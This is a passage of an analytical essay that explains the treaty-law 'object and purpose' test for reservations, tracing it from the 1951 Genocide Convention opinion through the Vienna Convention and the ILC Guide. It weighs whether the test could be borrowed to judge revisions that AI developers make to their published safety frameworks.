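# The Treaty "Object and Purpose" Test as a Standard for Voiding Changes to AI Safety Frameworks

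## Treaty reservations and developer safety frameworks: the basics

The object and purpose test is a rule of international law that limits the conditions states can attach when they join a treaty. A joining state may often opt out of some provisions or change how they apply to it, but not in a way that is "incompatible with the object and purpose of the treaty", in the words of Article 19(c) of the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969). The wording goes back to a 1951 opinion of the International Court of Justice.

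Companies that build the most capable AI systems publish safety frameworks, in which they promise to test their models for severe dangers and act on what they find. They also revise these frameworks, sometimes heavily. Suppose a company promises in its framework to stop developing a model if the necessary protections are not ready, then drops the promise from the next edition. Could anyone argue that the change is void because it defeats the framework's purpose?

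The Vienna Convention applies only to treaties between states (Article 1), so its "object and purpose" test does not directly govern a company's safety framework. The test could apply to a framework only by analogy, or because a developer or legislature chose to adopt it.

### Treaties, reservations and objections

The Convention defines a treaty as a written agreement between states under international law. In an invented example, twenty states that share an inland sea negotiate a treaty to clean it up. Each state must stop dumping toxic waste, test its own waters and send the results to every other party once a month, and take disputes to an arbitrator.

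Arvia, one of the twenty, signs the treaty. Its signature does not yet commit it to the whole treaty, because the text calls for ratification, the formal act by which a state declares to the others that it consents to be bound. Arvia's parliament votes in favour and its government deposits the ratification document. Arvia becomes a party once the treaty is also in force for it, which can be years later. The United Kingdom ratified the Vienna Convention on 25 June 1971, according to the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1980), the official British edition, and the Convention came into force only on 27 January 1980.

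When Arvia ratifies the treaty, it states in a note that it will pass on its test results every three months instead of every month. The note is a reservation, which is a unilateral statement a state makes when joining a treaty to exclude or modify the legal effect of some provisions for that state. The definition in Article 2 covers any such statement "however phrased or named". Even if Arvia called its note a clarification, it would still be a reservation because it changes what Arvia owes its neighbours.

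Some notes really are clarifications. If Arvia had written only that it understands "toxic waste" to mean the substances on the treaty's annexed list, it would have made an interpretative declaration. The UN's International Law Commission, a body of legal experts, drew up detailed guidance on telling such declarations from reservations. Under its *Guide to Practice on Reservations to Treaties* (2011, Centre for International Law text), the distinction depends on the legal effect the state intends, and the name the state gives its note is only a clue.

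Bermark does not mind Arvia's slower schedule, but Cestria does and sends an objection, which is a formal statement opposing another state's reservation. Cestria does not have to show that Arvia broke a rule. Under the Guide, a state may object even to a permissible reservation, although it should give its reasons where it can.

Article 21 of the Vienna Convention then works pair by pair:

- Between Arvia and Bermark, the monthly duty becomes a quarterly one, in both directions.
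- Between Arvia and Cestria, the testing provision does not apply to the extent of the reservation, while the rest of the treaty does. Cestria could have gone further and refused all treaty relations with Arvia, but only by stating that intention definitely.
- Between Bermark and Cestria, nothing changes, and results still go out every month.

### The three limbs of Article 19

Article 19 begins with a freedom. A state may formulate a reservation when it signs, ratifies, accepts, approves or accedes to a treaty (the last three are other routes to joining). The article then removes that freedom in three situations:

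- (a) the treaty prohibits the reservation;
- (b) the treaty allows only specified reservations, and this is not one of them;
- (c) in cases outside (a) and (b), the reservation is incompatible with the treaty's object and purpose.

The order matters because a reservation that fails under (a) doesn't have to be tested against the treaty's purpose. For example, if the twenty states had written a clause forbidding reservations to the dumping ban, Arvia's attempt to exempt its chemical plants would fail under (a). A treaty can also forbid a whole category of reservations, or all of them.

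Suppose instead that the clause allows reservations only to the arbitration provision. Arvia's quarterly schedule then fails under (b), even if it is harmless, because the negotiators have already decided what states may vary.

Finally, suppose they wrote nothing about reservations. Limb (c) is then the only limit. The quarterly schedule probably passes, since the neighbours still get the data, if later. The exemption for chemical plants probably fails, at least if those plants produce most of Arvia's toxic waste, because Arvia would be joining a treaty against dumping while keeping its right to dump. Most real reservations fall somewhere between these two, which makes the test difficult to apply.

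Lawyers call Article 19(c) residual because it applies only where the treaty does not itself settle which reservations states may make. But a treaty can settle this in part. Under the Guide in the Centre for International Law's text, if a treaty prohibits some reservations, any reservation outside the prohibition must still be compatible with the treaty's object and purpose. The same is true if a treaty allows reservations to a named provision but doesn't specify their content. If the sea treaty said "reservations to the arbitration provision are permitted", Arvia's reservation to that provision would therefore still have to pass the compatibility test.

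Because the test is a residual rule, anyone who borrows it would need it mainly for changes that nobody foresaw or could agree on beforehand. Negotiators who know exactly which promises must survive can name them, and then they have little need for a general standard.

In 1986, states extended the rule to a new kind of actor, international organisations. They adopted a second Vienna Convention for treaties involving these organisations and copied Article 19 into it, adding only the words needed to cover them. Pellet, in *The Vienna Conventions on the Law of Treaties*, a commentary edited by Corten and Klein, describes years of argument beforehand, in which the Soviet Union and its allies pressed for tighter limits on organisations than on states. Pellet, who was the Commission's special rapporteur on reservations, also describes the rules on reservations as largely customary law, which binds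 states generally and not only the Convention's parties. The precedent is of limited help to a case about companies, because organisations were to join treaties as parties and states deliberately extended the rule to them.

### What twelve months of silence does

A state that receives notice of a reservation can accept it, object to it or do nothing. Under Article 20(5) of the Vienna Convention, a state that does nothing is considered to have accepted the reservation twelve months after it received notice or on the date it consented to the treaty, whichever is later. This is called tacit acceptance.

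Suppose notice of Arvia's reservation reaches the other states on 1 March 2030. Cestria objects in May. Bermark, already a party to the treaty, does not respond, so it is treated as having accepted the reservation once a year has passed. A fourth state, Dorland, ratifies the treaty in June 2033. Dorland's deadline is the later of the end of that year and the date it ratifies, so it can object up to the day it ratifies, more than three years after the notice.

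The rule spares the reserving state a long wait. Arvia's ratification ordinarily takes effect as soon as one other state that has consented to the treaty accepts the reservation, so without a time limit, governments that never responded could keep Arvia out indefinitely. The drawback is that a government that neglects to respond is treated as having accepted the reservation. According to the Guide, a state cannot later withdraw its acceptance, and an objection sent after the deadline lacks some of the effects of a timely one.

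A treaty can instead set a different period or require express consent. If the treaty is the founding document of an international organisation, the organisation's competent organ normally has to accept the reservation, and the silence of individual members is not enough. Tacit acceptance settles the legal relations between two states, but lawyers disagree about whether it can validate a reservation that Article 19(c) forbids.

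### What a safety framework contains

A safety framework is a published document in which an AI developer states how it will test its models for severe risks and what it will do when it finds them. Examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) describes such documents as defining capability thresholds, committing the developer to evaluations that establish whether a model has crossed one, and specifying what happens when it has. They usually also contain governance rules on who makes these decisions and who checks them.

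A threshold describes a capability that would make a model markedly more dangerous. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra had met the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. By OpenAI's account, this means that a suitably equipped Astra can, without step-by-step human direction, find previously unknown security holes in a wide range of strongly defended systems and work out how to exploit them. OpenAI reached this judgement through further evaluations, after an earlier warning that Astra might meet the threshold. Because Astra met it, stronger safeguards were required.

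The consequences a framework attaches to a capability threshold can be stricter or looser. According to GovAI, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first edition of Anthropic's policy (2023) committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. The 2025 edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model that had passed a threshold once the required safeguards were working. If the company could not put them in place immediately, it committed to reducing the interim risk to acceptable levels.

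GovAI mentions a governance commitment to appoint a Responsible Scaling Officer. A later edition of Anthropic's framework gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, set up to keep the company to its stated mission, the power to request outside review of the company's risk reports.

Zhu counts twelve developers that published safety frameworks following the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each issued a first version before the summit. California now requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires its signatories to maintain one.

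### One author, many editions

No second party signs a developer's safety framework. The developer writes, interprets and changes it, generally without needing outside consent. Anthropic (2026) called its policy a "voluntary framework" when announcing version 3.0 in February 2026. On its page of current and past versions, Anthropic (2026) describes version 3.0 as a "comprehensive rewrite" and the policy as a "living document" that it expects to change further.

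Anthropic published nine numbered versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in the last five months of that period. Some changed very little; version 2.2 amended a footnote about which insiders a security standard had to guard against. Together, though, the revisions changed the policy a great deal. The first edition was organised around "AI Safety Levels", each with its own required protections. The main chapters of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) cover recommendations for the industry, a safety roadmap, risk reports and governance, and the notes on the levels are in an appendix.

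A developer may also revise its framework just as the framework begins to constrain it. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August 2026, after Astra had come close to the critical threshold in cybersecurity. Two weeks later the company announced that the model had met the threshold. The timing is not evidence that OpenAI weakened anything, and a dangerous new capability is a good reason to review the rules. But outsiders will want a way to tell whether such a revision improves the framework or lets the developer avoid its commitments.

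Zhu provides the best available figures on whether revisions tend to strengthen or weaken commitments. The study traced commitments through twelve pairs of successive framework versions from seven developers to find material changes, which alter a commitment's substance and not just its wording. Of the 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75 percent) weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. The share stays between 67 and 78 percent when any single developer is left out. Language models did much of the coding and no second person checked it independently, so the exact figure should be treated with some caution.

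Whether a change weakens or strengthens a framework does not settle whether it is legitimate. A developer may drop a commitment because the test behind it measured nothing useful, or because a better safeguard has replaced it. The 75 percent figure also excludes 173 wholly new commitments that the developers added in the same revisions. A useful standard would have to distinguish sensible repairs from real retreats rather than object to every weakening.

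Treaty law has dealt with a similar sorting problem for decades. Before borrowing its "object and purpose" test, we need to know where the test came from, what "object and purpose" means, who has the authority to apply it, and what happens to a reservation that fails. We also need to know whether a document with one author and no other parties is enough like a treaty for the test to work, and how revisions that developers have made would fare under it.

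## The 1951 court opinion that created the test

The UN General Assembly approved the Genocide Convention unanimously on 9 December 1948. It obliged states to prevent and punish genocide but had no article on reservations, and states that wanted to join soon began attaching them. *Dissenting Opinion of Judges Guerrero, Sir Arnold McNair, Read, Hsu Mo* (1951) counts eighteen reservations from eight states by the end of 1950. Some concerned trials in national courts, extradition or the immunity of rulers. All eight states made a reservation about Article IX, which lets the parties take disputes under the Convention to the International Court of Justice. Other states objected to some of these reservations.

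The objections created a practical problem for the UN Secretary-General, who, as the Convention's depositary, received and recorded states' ratifications. The Convention needed twenty ratifications or accessions to enter into force, and he had to decide whether to count those that came with reservations. Sir Humphrey Waldock, who later led the International Law Commission's work on treaty law, recounts in his 1962 report to the Commission that the Secretary-General had difficulty fixing the date of entry into force and took the matter to the General Assembly.

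### The rule that everyone had to agree

The UN Secretary-General had been following a rule inherited from the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor. In 1925 Austria signed a convention on opium and other drugs with a reservation that excluded some of its controls on the drug trade. Governments disagreed over whether Austria needed the other parties' consent, and the League's Council referred the matter to a committee of legal experts. The experts answered in 1927 that a reservation was valid only if every contracting party accepted it, just as every party would have had to accept it during the negotiations. Otherwise both the reservation and the signature attached to it were "null and void". The Council told the League's Secretary-General to follow this principle.

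Under this unanimity rule, Cestria could have kept Arvia out of the sea treaty by objecting to the quarterly schedule, even if the other eighteen states accepted it. The rule keeps the text intact, because no state has to accept a partner on terms it did not agree to. It also gives every party a veto, and it could be slow. Guerrero and colleagues mention that Hungary joined the 1926 Slavery Convention with a reservation in April 1927. In August 1930 the League was still waiting for fourteen states to reply. The UN Secretary-General shortened the wait by setting a date after which he treated silence as consent.

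States in the Americas had a looser system. Under principles that the Pan-American Union's governing board set out in 1932, a state could ratify with a reservation even if others objected. The treaty then applied, as modified, between that state and those that accepted the reservation, but not between that state and the objectors. The International Law Commission (1951) thought this might suit a region with close historical ties, but warned that it tended to split one multilateral treaty into a series of bilateral ones.

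UN members were deeply divided between the two approaches. On 16 November 1950 the General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion, a legal answer that does not formally bind states. It put three questions:

- I. Can a state be a party to the Genocide Convention while it maintains a reservation that some parties object to and others do not?
- II. If so, what is the reservation's effect between that state and the objectors, and between that state and those who accept?
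- III. Does it matter if the objection comes from a state that has signed but not ratified, or has not even signed?

In the same resolution, the Assembly asked the International Law Commission to study reservations to multilateral treaties in general.

### The majority's argument

The Court answered on 28 May 1951. The majority in the International Court of Justice's *Advisory Opinion on Reservations to the Convention on Genocide* (1951) accepted that a reservation has no effect against a state that has not agreed to it. What divided the judges was whether one state's refusal should also shut the reserving state out of the treaty with everyone else. The majority reasoned as follows:

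1. A treaty is a free agreement, so no party may frustrate or impair its purpose and reason for being, either alone or through a side agreement.
2. The General Assembly and the states that adopted the Genocide Convention wanted as many states as possible to join.
3. Excluding a state because somebody objects to a minor reservation would defeat that aim. The Convention would cover fewer states, and its moral principles would carry less authority.
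4. Accepting every reservation would sacrifice the Convention's object for the sake of numbers.
5. The object and purpose therefore limit both the freedom to make reservations and the freedom to object to them, and compatibility is the criterion for both.

The judges based the second premise on the special character of this treaty. The Convention was open to states well beyond the UN's membership, and its principles bound states even without a treaty. The judges also observed that the parties had only a shared interest in it and no interests of their own. In a trade treaty, a reservation that lets one state keep a tariff costs its partners money, so they may fairly complain that the bargain has changed. The majority thought the idea of such a contractual balance made no sense in a treaty against genocide.

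The majority also had to show that the Convention allowed reservations at all. It pointed to a debate in the Assembly's legal committee in December 1948, just before the Convention's adoption, in which several delegates announced that their governments could sign or ratify only with reservations. From this it inferred that the Assembly had reached an understanding on reservations. Individual clauses had also passed by majority vote, so an outvoted state might need a reservation before it could join.

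The third and fourth premises reject two opposite views that governments had pressed, one that sovereignty entitles a state to join with any reservation it likes and the other that every party must consent. The conclusion does not strictly follow, because other rules lie between these extremes. For example, a treaty could require a set share of the parties to accept a reservation, and the Commission later weighed a "collegiate" system of that kind. The majority asserted that any view other than its own would lead to one of the two bad results, but it did not examine such a threshold.

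The majority also took the Convention's purpose to include both wide membership, which counted in favour of admitting reservations, and a humanitarian aim, which counted against destructive ones. Only the second argument carries over if someone applies the test to a document that has no members to attract.

### Each state judges for itself

The Court divided seven to five on all three questions. On Question I, it held that the reserving state can be regarded as a party if, and only if, its reservation is compatible with the Convention's object and purpose. On Question II, it held that a party that objects to the reservation as incompatible can treat the reserving state as not being a party, while a party that accepts the reservation as compatible can treat that state as a party. On Question III, it held that an objection from a state that had signed but not ratified would take effect once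 that state ratified, and that an objection from a state that had not signed or joined had no legal effect.

The first two answers are hard to reconcile. In its answer to Question I, the Court treats compatibility as a fact about the reservation, but in its answer to Question II, compatibility depends on what each party "considers". The Court told each state to appraise reservations "individually and from its own standpoint". Suppose Arvia exempts its chemical plants from the dumping ban, and the same rules govern the sea treaty. Cestria judges the exemption incompatible and Bermark judges it compatible. Under the second answer, Arvia is a party in relation to Bermark but not in relation to Cestria, even though the first answer implies that it must either be a party or not.

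The majority admitted that such disagreements would have real disadvantages. It expected them to be manageable because all the states had a duty to apply the same criterion and could be assumed to want to keep at least the essentials of the Convention intact. If two states still disagreed, they could take the dispute to court, either by special agreement or under Article IX. The Article IX route looked doubtful in 1951 because all eight reserving states had a reservation about that article.

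The two answers fit together most naturally if compatibility is a question of law with a right answer, each state must first judge it honestly, and a court can correct mistakes. This leaves the test without a common judge whenever no court takes the case, and lawyers still dispute who decides. The Court described the Assembly's questions as "purely abstract" and did not say whether any of the eighteen reservations would pass the test.

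### The dissents

Judges Guerrero, McNair, Read and Hsu Mo wrote a joint dissent, the first part of which is mostly legal history. They argued that treaties rest on consent and that the unanimity rule applies this principle to reservations. They cited legal writers and League of Nations practice, and showed that the UN Secretary-General was requiring unanimous consent in the year the Assembly adopted the Genocide Convention.

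The four judges also pointed out that negotiators who wanted to allow reservations knew how to do it. A 1928 treaty on settling disputes listed the kinds of dispute that a joining state could exclude. The European human rights convention of 1950 allowed a state to make a reservation for a law already in force on its territory, and banned reservations of a general character. Even the American system depended on rules that the states concerned had adopted in advance. The Genocide Convention contained no such provision, so the judges concluded that its drafters had relied on the existing rule.

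The majority replied that states had objected to reservations too rarely for a legal rule to form. It called the League's principle an administrative practice and noted that many UN members in the Americas followed a different practice. The Secretary-General had clearly been applying the unanimity rule, but the practice of one office is weak evidence of what the fifty-six states that voted for the Convention intended.

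The dissent is stronger in its later pages, where the judges ask whether the new rule could work. Guerrero and colleagues observed that the test forces states to sort a treaty's provisions into major and minor ones. Repressing genocide is obviously part of the Convention's purpose, but it is less clear whether the articles on enforcement are. One state might say that the purpose is to punish the crime and that the choice of court is a detail, while another might answer that a ban nobody can enforce is worth little. The dissenters called this "the heart of the matter", because the reservations in dispute concerned those articles.

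The dissenting judges then worked through what would happen if nobody knew which states were parties. If one of the first twenty ratifications carried a reservation, some of the earlier parties might accept it and others might not. For those that accepted it, the Convention would enter into force ninety days after the twentieth ratification. The others would count only nineteen ratifications, so for them the Convention would not be in force. The majority had no answer to whether a later ruling that the reservation was incompatible would end the Convention's force or mean that it had never been in force. The Secretary-General was depositary of more than sixty multilateral conventions at the time, and his representative had told the Court how much depended on knowing whether a state was a party.

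The four judges put an intact text ahead of wide membership. They agreed that the Assembly had wanted many parties, but "not universality at any price". They would rather lose a state that insisted on its reservation than admit it against the wishes of states that had accepted every obligation. They knew of no case in which a state had abused its right to refuse a reservation. But a state can use its veto in good faith and still exclude a useful partner over something small. This was the majority's worry, and the dissent does not really deal with it.

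The four also doubted that the new rule could be confined to the Genocide Convention, as the majority had intended. Events proved them right.

Judge Alvarez dissented separately, arguing that conventions of such fundamental importance should allow no reservations. He predicted that reserving states and objectors would always disagree about whether a reservation was compatible, and that the resulting disputes would swamp the Court.

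### From the Commission's refusal to Article 19(c)

The International Law Commission sided with the dissenters two months later. In its 1951 report, it described the compatibility test as "not suitable" for multilateral treaties in general. The Commission thought that parties ordinarily regard a treaty as an integral whole, so that a reservation to any provision may impair its purpose. It also saw no objective way to settle disagreements between states over whether a reservation was compatible. It recommended keeping the Secretary-General's practice with some changes. Under these changes, a state that had signed but not ratified could block a newcomer by objecting, but it would lose that power if it did not ratify within twelve months. Above all, the Commission urged negotiators to write rules on reservations into their treaties.

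In a resolution of January 1952, the General Assembly told the Secretary-General to follow the Court's opinion for the Genocide Convention, without choosing a rule for future UN conventions. For those, he was to circulate reservations and objections and let each state draw its own legal conclusions. The legal committee had approved the text by 23 votes to 18. Pellet's 1995 report to the International Law Commission quotes the commentator Fenwick, who called the result "a rule which is no rule at all". According to *Reservations to multilateral conventions*, the Commission's guide to its own work, the Assembly extended the practice in 1959 to conventions concluded before 1952. In effect, the Secretary-General had stopped turning states away because of an objection, and the unanimity rule lost much of its force without being repealed.

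The International Law Commission still supported the unanimity rule as late as 1961, according to Pellet's seventh report to it. Sir Hersch Lauterpacht, its rapporteur on treaties in 1953 and 1954, thought that unanimity was probably still the law but no longer satisfactory. He drafted four alternatives, one of which would have had a chamber of the International Court of Justice rule on reservations. He also remarked, with some malice by Pellet's account, that the Court had developed the law although its function is to apply it, while the Commission had mostly restated the law although its task includes developing it. The Commission ran out of time to discuss his proposals.

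Waldock's 1962 report abandoned the unanimity rule, which he argued had become impractical because so many new states might now join any treaty. A state that disliked a reservation could protect itself by objecting, since this would keep the treaty from applying between it and the reserving state. But Waldock did not rely heavily on the Court's test. His draft asked a reserving state to "have regard to" compatibility with the treaty's object and purpose, but made its status as a party depend on whether other states consented. One acceptance was enough to make it a party in relation to the accepting state.

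A divided Commission adopted this flexible system and gave the test a larger role than Waldock had proposed. Under the 1962 draft, if a state objected to a reservation as incompatible, the treaty would not enter into force between that state and the reserving state unless the objecting state said otherwise. The Commission conceded in its commentary that compatibility was partly "a matter of subjective appreciation".

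Governments generally liked the flexible system but disagreed about the test. Poland feared it would restrict the right to make reservations too much, Denmark found it too vague, and Argentina considered it unnecessary. Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States wanted it stronger and, if possible, more objective. Waldock kept it, arguing that an incompatible reservation would be contrary to good faith and that the test was unlikely to deter many states from joining. In the Commission's final draft of 1966, compatibility became a condition for making a reservation at all, as it is in Article 19(c). Tomuschat (1967), in *Admissibility and Legal Effects of Reservations to Multilateral Treaties*, described the draft as a compromise in which the old unanimity rule had not prevailed. The Commission nevertheless wrote in its commentary that admissibility under this test depended very much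 on how the other states saw the reservation.

The states that met in Vienna in 1968 and 1969 to turn the draft into a treaty also adopted a Soviet proposal to reverse the presumption about objections. Under the 1962 draft, if Cestria had objected on grounds of incompatibility and said nothing more, the sea treaty would not have been in force between it and Arvia at all. Because of the change, Cestria's objection left the rest of the treaty in force between them.

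The 1969 Convention thus kept the Court's criterion but dropped the consequence the Court had attached to it. Under the 1951 opinion, a state with an incompatible reservation could not be a party. Article 19(c) bars such reservations, but the Convention does not say what happens to the ratification of a state that makes one anyway. In his 1995 report to the International Law Commission, Pellet called the test's exact role the most remarkable of the Convention's ambiguities on reservations. He also thought this vagueness had helped get the system adopted, since governments with opposite views could all vote for it. The Convention does not define "object and purpose" either, although the four dissenters had asked in 1951 what the phrase meant.

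## What "object and purpose" means and how it is found

The Vienna Convention uses the phrase "object and purpose" in eight provisions, two of which deal with reservations. The others include rules on how to interpret a treaty, what a state must not do between signing and ratifying it, and which breaches are serious enough to let the other parties suspend or end it. In its commentary on reservations, part of the United Nations report on its 2007 session, the International Law Commission had little doubt that the phrase means the same in all eight. It inferred that a lawyer should look for the treaty's "essence" or overall "mission" rather than examine the articles one by one.

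Waldock had relied on the same link in 1965 when he defended the test. Under the Commission's draft, a state that had only signed a treaty had to refrain from acts that would frustrate the treaty's objects. He found it strange that the same state might then be free to defeat those objects with a reservation. This is a good reason to limit reservations, but it doesn't show where the limit lies.

International judges have often used the phrase without explaining how they identified a treaty's purpose. In 1927 the Permanent Court of International Justice called it "obvious" that the object of the 1856 Treaty of Paris was freedom of navigation. The Commission observed that the International Court of Justice, which succeeded the Permanent Court, also often asserts a treaty's purpose without explanation.

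### The Commission's definition

In its 2011 Guide the Commission finally defined incompatibility. Under guideline 3.1.5, in the Centre for International Law's text, a reservation is incompatible with a treaty's object and purpose if three conditions hold together:

1. The reservation affects an essential element of the treaty.
2. That element is necessary to the treaty's "general tenour", meaning its overall sense and direction.
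3. The effect is such that the reservation impairs the treaty's *raison d'être*, its reason for being.

Arvia's exemption for its chemical plants and its quarterly reporting schedule both affect elements that the sea treaty arguably needs. The exemption affects the ban on dumping, which the other duties exist to support, and the schedule affects the data that the neighbours need to check on each other. Only the exemption also meets the third condition, by impairing the treaty's reason for being.

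An essential element of a treaty need not be a whole article. In *Hossam Ezzat v. Egypt* (2016), a case about religious freedom, the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights relied on the International Law Commission's commentary in saying that the element may be a norm, a right or an obligation, read in its context.

The main difficulty is deciding what counts as impairment. Suppose Arvia makes a reservation exempting one research station that puts a few litres of solvent into the sea each year. The exemption limits the most important duty in the treaty but does it very little harm. If the station discharged a thousand times as much, the answer might be different even though the reservation's wording would be the same.

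The definition is also somewhat circular. "Essential", "necessary" and "reason for being" are close in meaning to the phrase they explain, so a lawyer who cannot identify a treaty's object and purpose will not find it much easier to identify its *raison d'être*. Still, the Commission improved the test by separating the importance of a provision from the damage a reservation does to the treaty. An objecting state cannot win merely by showing that a reservation concerns an important article, and the reserving state cannot defend the reservation by listing all the other duties it has accepted.

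Article 19(c) is treaty law, but the guideline is not binding because the Guide is expert advice. In its introduction to the Guide, in a 2011 United Nations document, the Commission declined to say which guidelines are existing law and which are proposals for new law.

### Where to look for the purpose

Under Guideline 3.1.5.1, an interpreter determines the object and purpose in good faith from the treaty's terms in their context, particularly its title and preamble. The interpreter may also consider the preparatory work (the drafts and debates that led to the text), the circumstances in which states concluded the treaty and, where appropriate, the parties' later practice.

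The Commission's 2007 draft treated the title, like the preparatory work, as supporting evidence, did not mention the preamble, and counted later practice only if the parties had agreed on it. The final version gives the title and preamble more weight and no longer requires agreement on practice, so an interpreter can rely on practice that some parties dispute. Practice also changes over time. Sir Gerald Fitzmaurice, who later sat on the International Court of Justice, argued in 1957 that a treaty's object and purpose develops as states gain experience of running the treaty. If he was right, a preamble is good evidence of the purpose at signing but weaker evidence of the purpose forty years later.

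Titles and preambles are most useful when a treaty has one aim. Suppose the sea treaty's title names toxic waste, while its preamble mentions fish stocks, drinking water, friendly relations and coastal economic development. A state that wants to exempt its factories will quote the part about economic development.

French-speaking lawyers often distinguish a treaty's object, the rights and duties it creates, from its purpose, the result the parties want. Lawyers trained in the German or English tradition tend to doubt that the distinction helps. According to the United Nations summary record of one debate, Paula Escarameia, a member of the Commission, wanted a fuller analysis of the two terms and thought that a state should not be able to make a reservation contrary to either.

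The distinction between object and purpose matters when a state offers a substitute for a treaty obligation. Suppose Arvia keeps the right to dump waste but promises to remove an equal weight from the seabed every year. Under the Guide this is a reservation even if Arvia considers the substitute equivalent. It may serve the treaty's purpose, a cleaner sea, well, but it is contrary to the object, which is the ban on dumping itself. Guideline 3.1.5 merges object and purpose in the words *raison d'être*, so an interpreter could approve or reject Arvia's substitute.

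### Attempts at a method

In 1998 the scholars Isabelle Buffard and Karl Zemanek reviewed the case law and the literature and concluded that object and purpose is "something of an enigma". They proposed a two-stage method. The interpreter first forms a provisional view from the title, the preamble and any articles that set out a programme, then tests it against the rest of the text. The method gave them a clear answer for treaties about a single human right but was much less helpful for treaties that list many rights. The International Law Commission found the scholarly attempts at a general method disappointing.

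*The ILC Guide to Practice on Reservations to Treaties* (Gervasi, 2019) cites Jan Klabbers, among others, for a clash between human rights treaties and the Vienna Convention's rules on reservations. Those rules depend on reciprocity. If Arvia reserves the right to report only every three months, Bermark may do the same to Arvia, which gives Arvia a reason not to ask for too much. Under a human rights treaty, however, a state that reserves the right to censor newspapers loses nothing when its neighbours gain the same freedom. The object and purpose test is therefore almost the only restraint on reservations to human rights treaties, and these are the treaties whose purpose Buffard and Zemanek found hardest to identify.

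Jonas and Saunders, in *The Object and Purpose of a Treaty* (2010), proposed a separate method for each of the phrase's three main uses:

- When interpreting a treaty, the reader moves back and forth between a single provision and the logic of all the provisions together.
- When judging a reservation, the reader asks whether it preserves "rule coherence", an idea they took from the international lawyer Thomas Franck.
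- When a state has signed but not ratified, its duty not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose keeps things as they are while its legislature reviews the treaty.

Franck considers a rule coherent if it treats like cases alike and fits the principles behind the rules around it. On this approach, a reservation fails if the duties that remain no longer make sense together. Without the dumping ban, Arvia would still have to test its waters and report the results, but the reports would only record its own dumping. The approach is attractive because an interpreter can look for contradictions in the text and does not have to rank values. Its weakness is that a state can sometimes remove a whole subject without creating a contradiction. If a state strikes the ban on torture from a treaty that lists thirty rights, the other twenty-nine may still make sense together.

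### Rules for particular kinds of reservation

The Commission added six further guidelines for reservations that tend to cause trouble.

**Vague reservations.** Under guideline 3.1.5.2, a state must word its reservation clearly enough for others to understand it and assess whether it is compatible with the treaty's object and purpose. Pellet had proposed a stricter rule that any reservation too vague to assess was incompatible. The Commission did not adopt it, reasoning that nobody can tell whether a reservation is incompatible without knowing what it means. It recommended a "reservations dialogue", in which other parties and treaty bodies ask the reserving state to explain, narrow or withdraw its reservation. Gervasi objects that a state could then escape the test by being vague, because the dialogue is voluntary. This seems right to me as a matter of incentives. Negotiators who foresee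 the problem can forbid general reservations, as the European Convention on Human Rights does.

A state may make a reservation to protect specific rules of its domestic law that are in force at the time, but the reservation must not affect an essential element of the treaty or its general tenor (guideline 3.1.5.5). Read literally, this is stricter than the main definition, which rules out a reservation only if it also damages the treaty's reason for being. The permission does not cover reservations that protect "our constitution" in general or laws the state may pass later.

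**Custom and emergencies.** Under guideline 3.1.5.3, a state can make a reservation to a treaty provision that repeats a rule of customary law, but the customary rule still binds the state. Guideline 3.1.5.4 covers rights that a state may not suspend even in an emergency. A reservation to such a right must be compatible with the treaty's essential rights and obligations, and the interpreter must give weight to the parties' decision to protect the right from suspension.

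**Interdependent obligations.** For treaties with many connected rights and duties, guideline 3.1.5.6 requires an interpreter to consider how the duties depend on each other, how important the provision is to the treaty's general tenor, and how far the reservation affects the treaty. The 2007 draft was expressly about human rights treaties, but the Commission chose neutral wording to avoid suggesting that such treaties were special. Gervasi thinks the guideline adds little, because importance and impact are already part of the main definition. He also considers "interdependent" misleading for human rights treaties. One state's breach of a disarmament treaty may excuse the others from disarming, but a state's mistreatment of its own people does not excuse its neighbour from human rights duties.

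Guideline 3.1.5.7 allows a state to refuse a treaty's court or monitoring procedure, with two exceptions. A state may not refuse a provision that is essential to the treaty's reason for being. If the treaty's purpose is to set up such a procedure, a state also may not exclude itself from that procedure for duties it has already accepted. An example of such a treaty is an optional protocol that exists only to let individuals file complaints.

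### How broadly to state a purpose

An interpreter who follows all these guidelines must still choose how generally to state the purpose, and that choice can decide the case. The table applies three statements of the Genocide Convention's purpose to two reservations. One reservation keeps a ruler's immunity from trial for genocide, and the other refuses the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction under Article IX.

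| The Convention's purpose | Immunity for rulers | Refusal of the Court |
|---|---|---|
| To condemn genocide and free humanity from it | Arguable, since the state still condemns the crime | Compatible |
| To make states prevent genocide and punish those responsible | Incompatible, since genocide usually needs a government behind it | Probably compatible, since national courts can still punish |
| To make states prevent and punish genocide, and answer to a court if they fail | Incompatible | Incompatible |

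The text supports all three statements. Its preamble refers to freeing humanity from genocide, its title refers to prevention and punishment, and Article IX provides for recourse to the court.

In the table, the reserving state does better as the purpose becomes broader. This assumes that a reservation is invalid only if it makes the purpose unattainable, since a broad purpose can still be achieved despite almost any reservation. If making the purpose harder to reach were enough, a broad purpose would rule out nearly every reservation, because almost every article does a little to free humanity from genocide. The words "essential" and "impairs" in guideline 3.1.5 favour the more lenient standard.

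A very narrow statement of purpose causes the opposite problem. If the purpose includes everything the articles require, every reservation defeats part of it, and the test becomes a ban on reservations. The Commission came close to this position in 1951, when it argued that parties regard a treaty as an integral whole. A sensible statement lies in between. As a rough check, the interpreter can try to think of one reservation that would plainly fail the test and one that would plainly pass. If either is impossible to imagine, the interpreter has probably stated the purpose too broadly or too narrowly.

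### Religious and constitutional reservations to the women's convention

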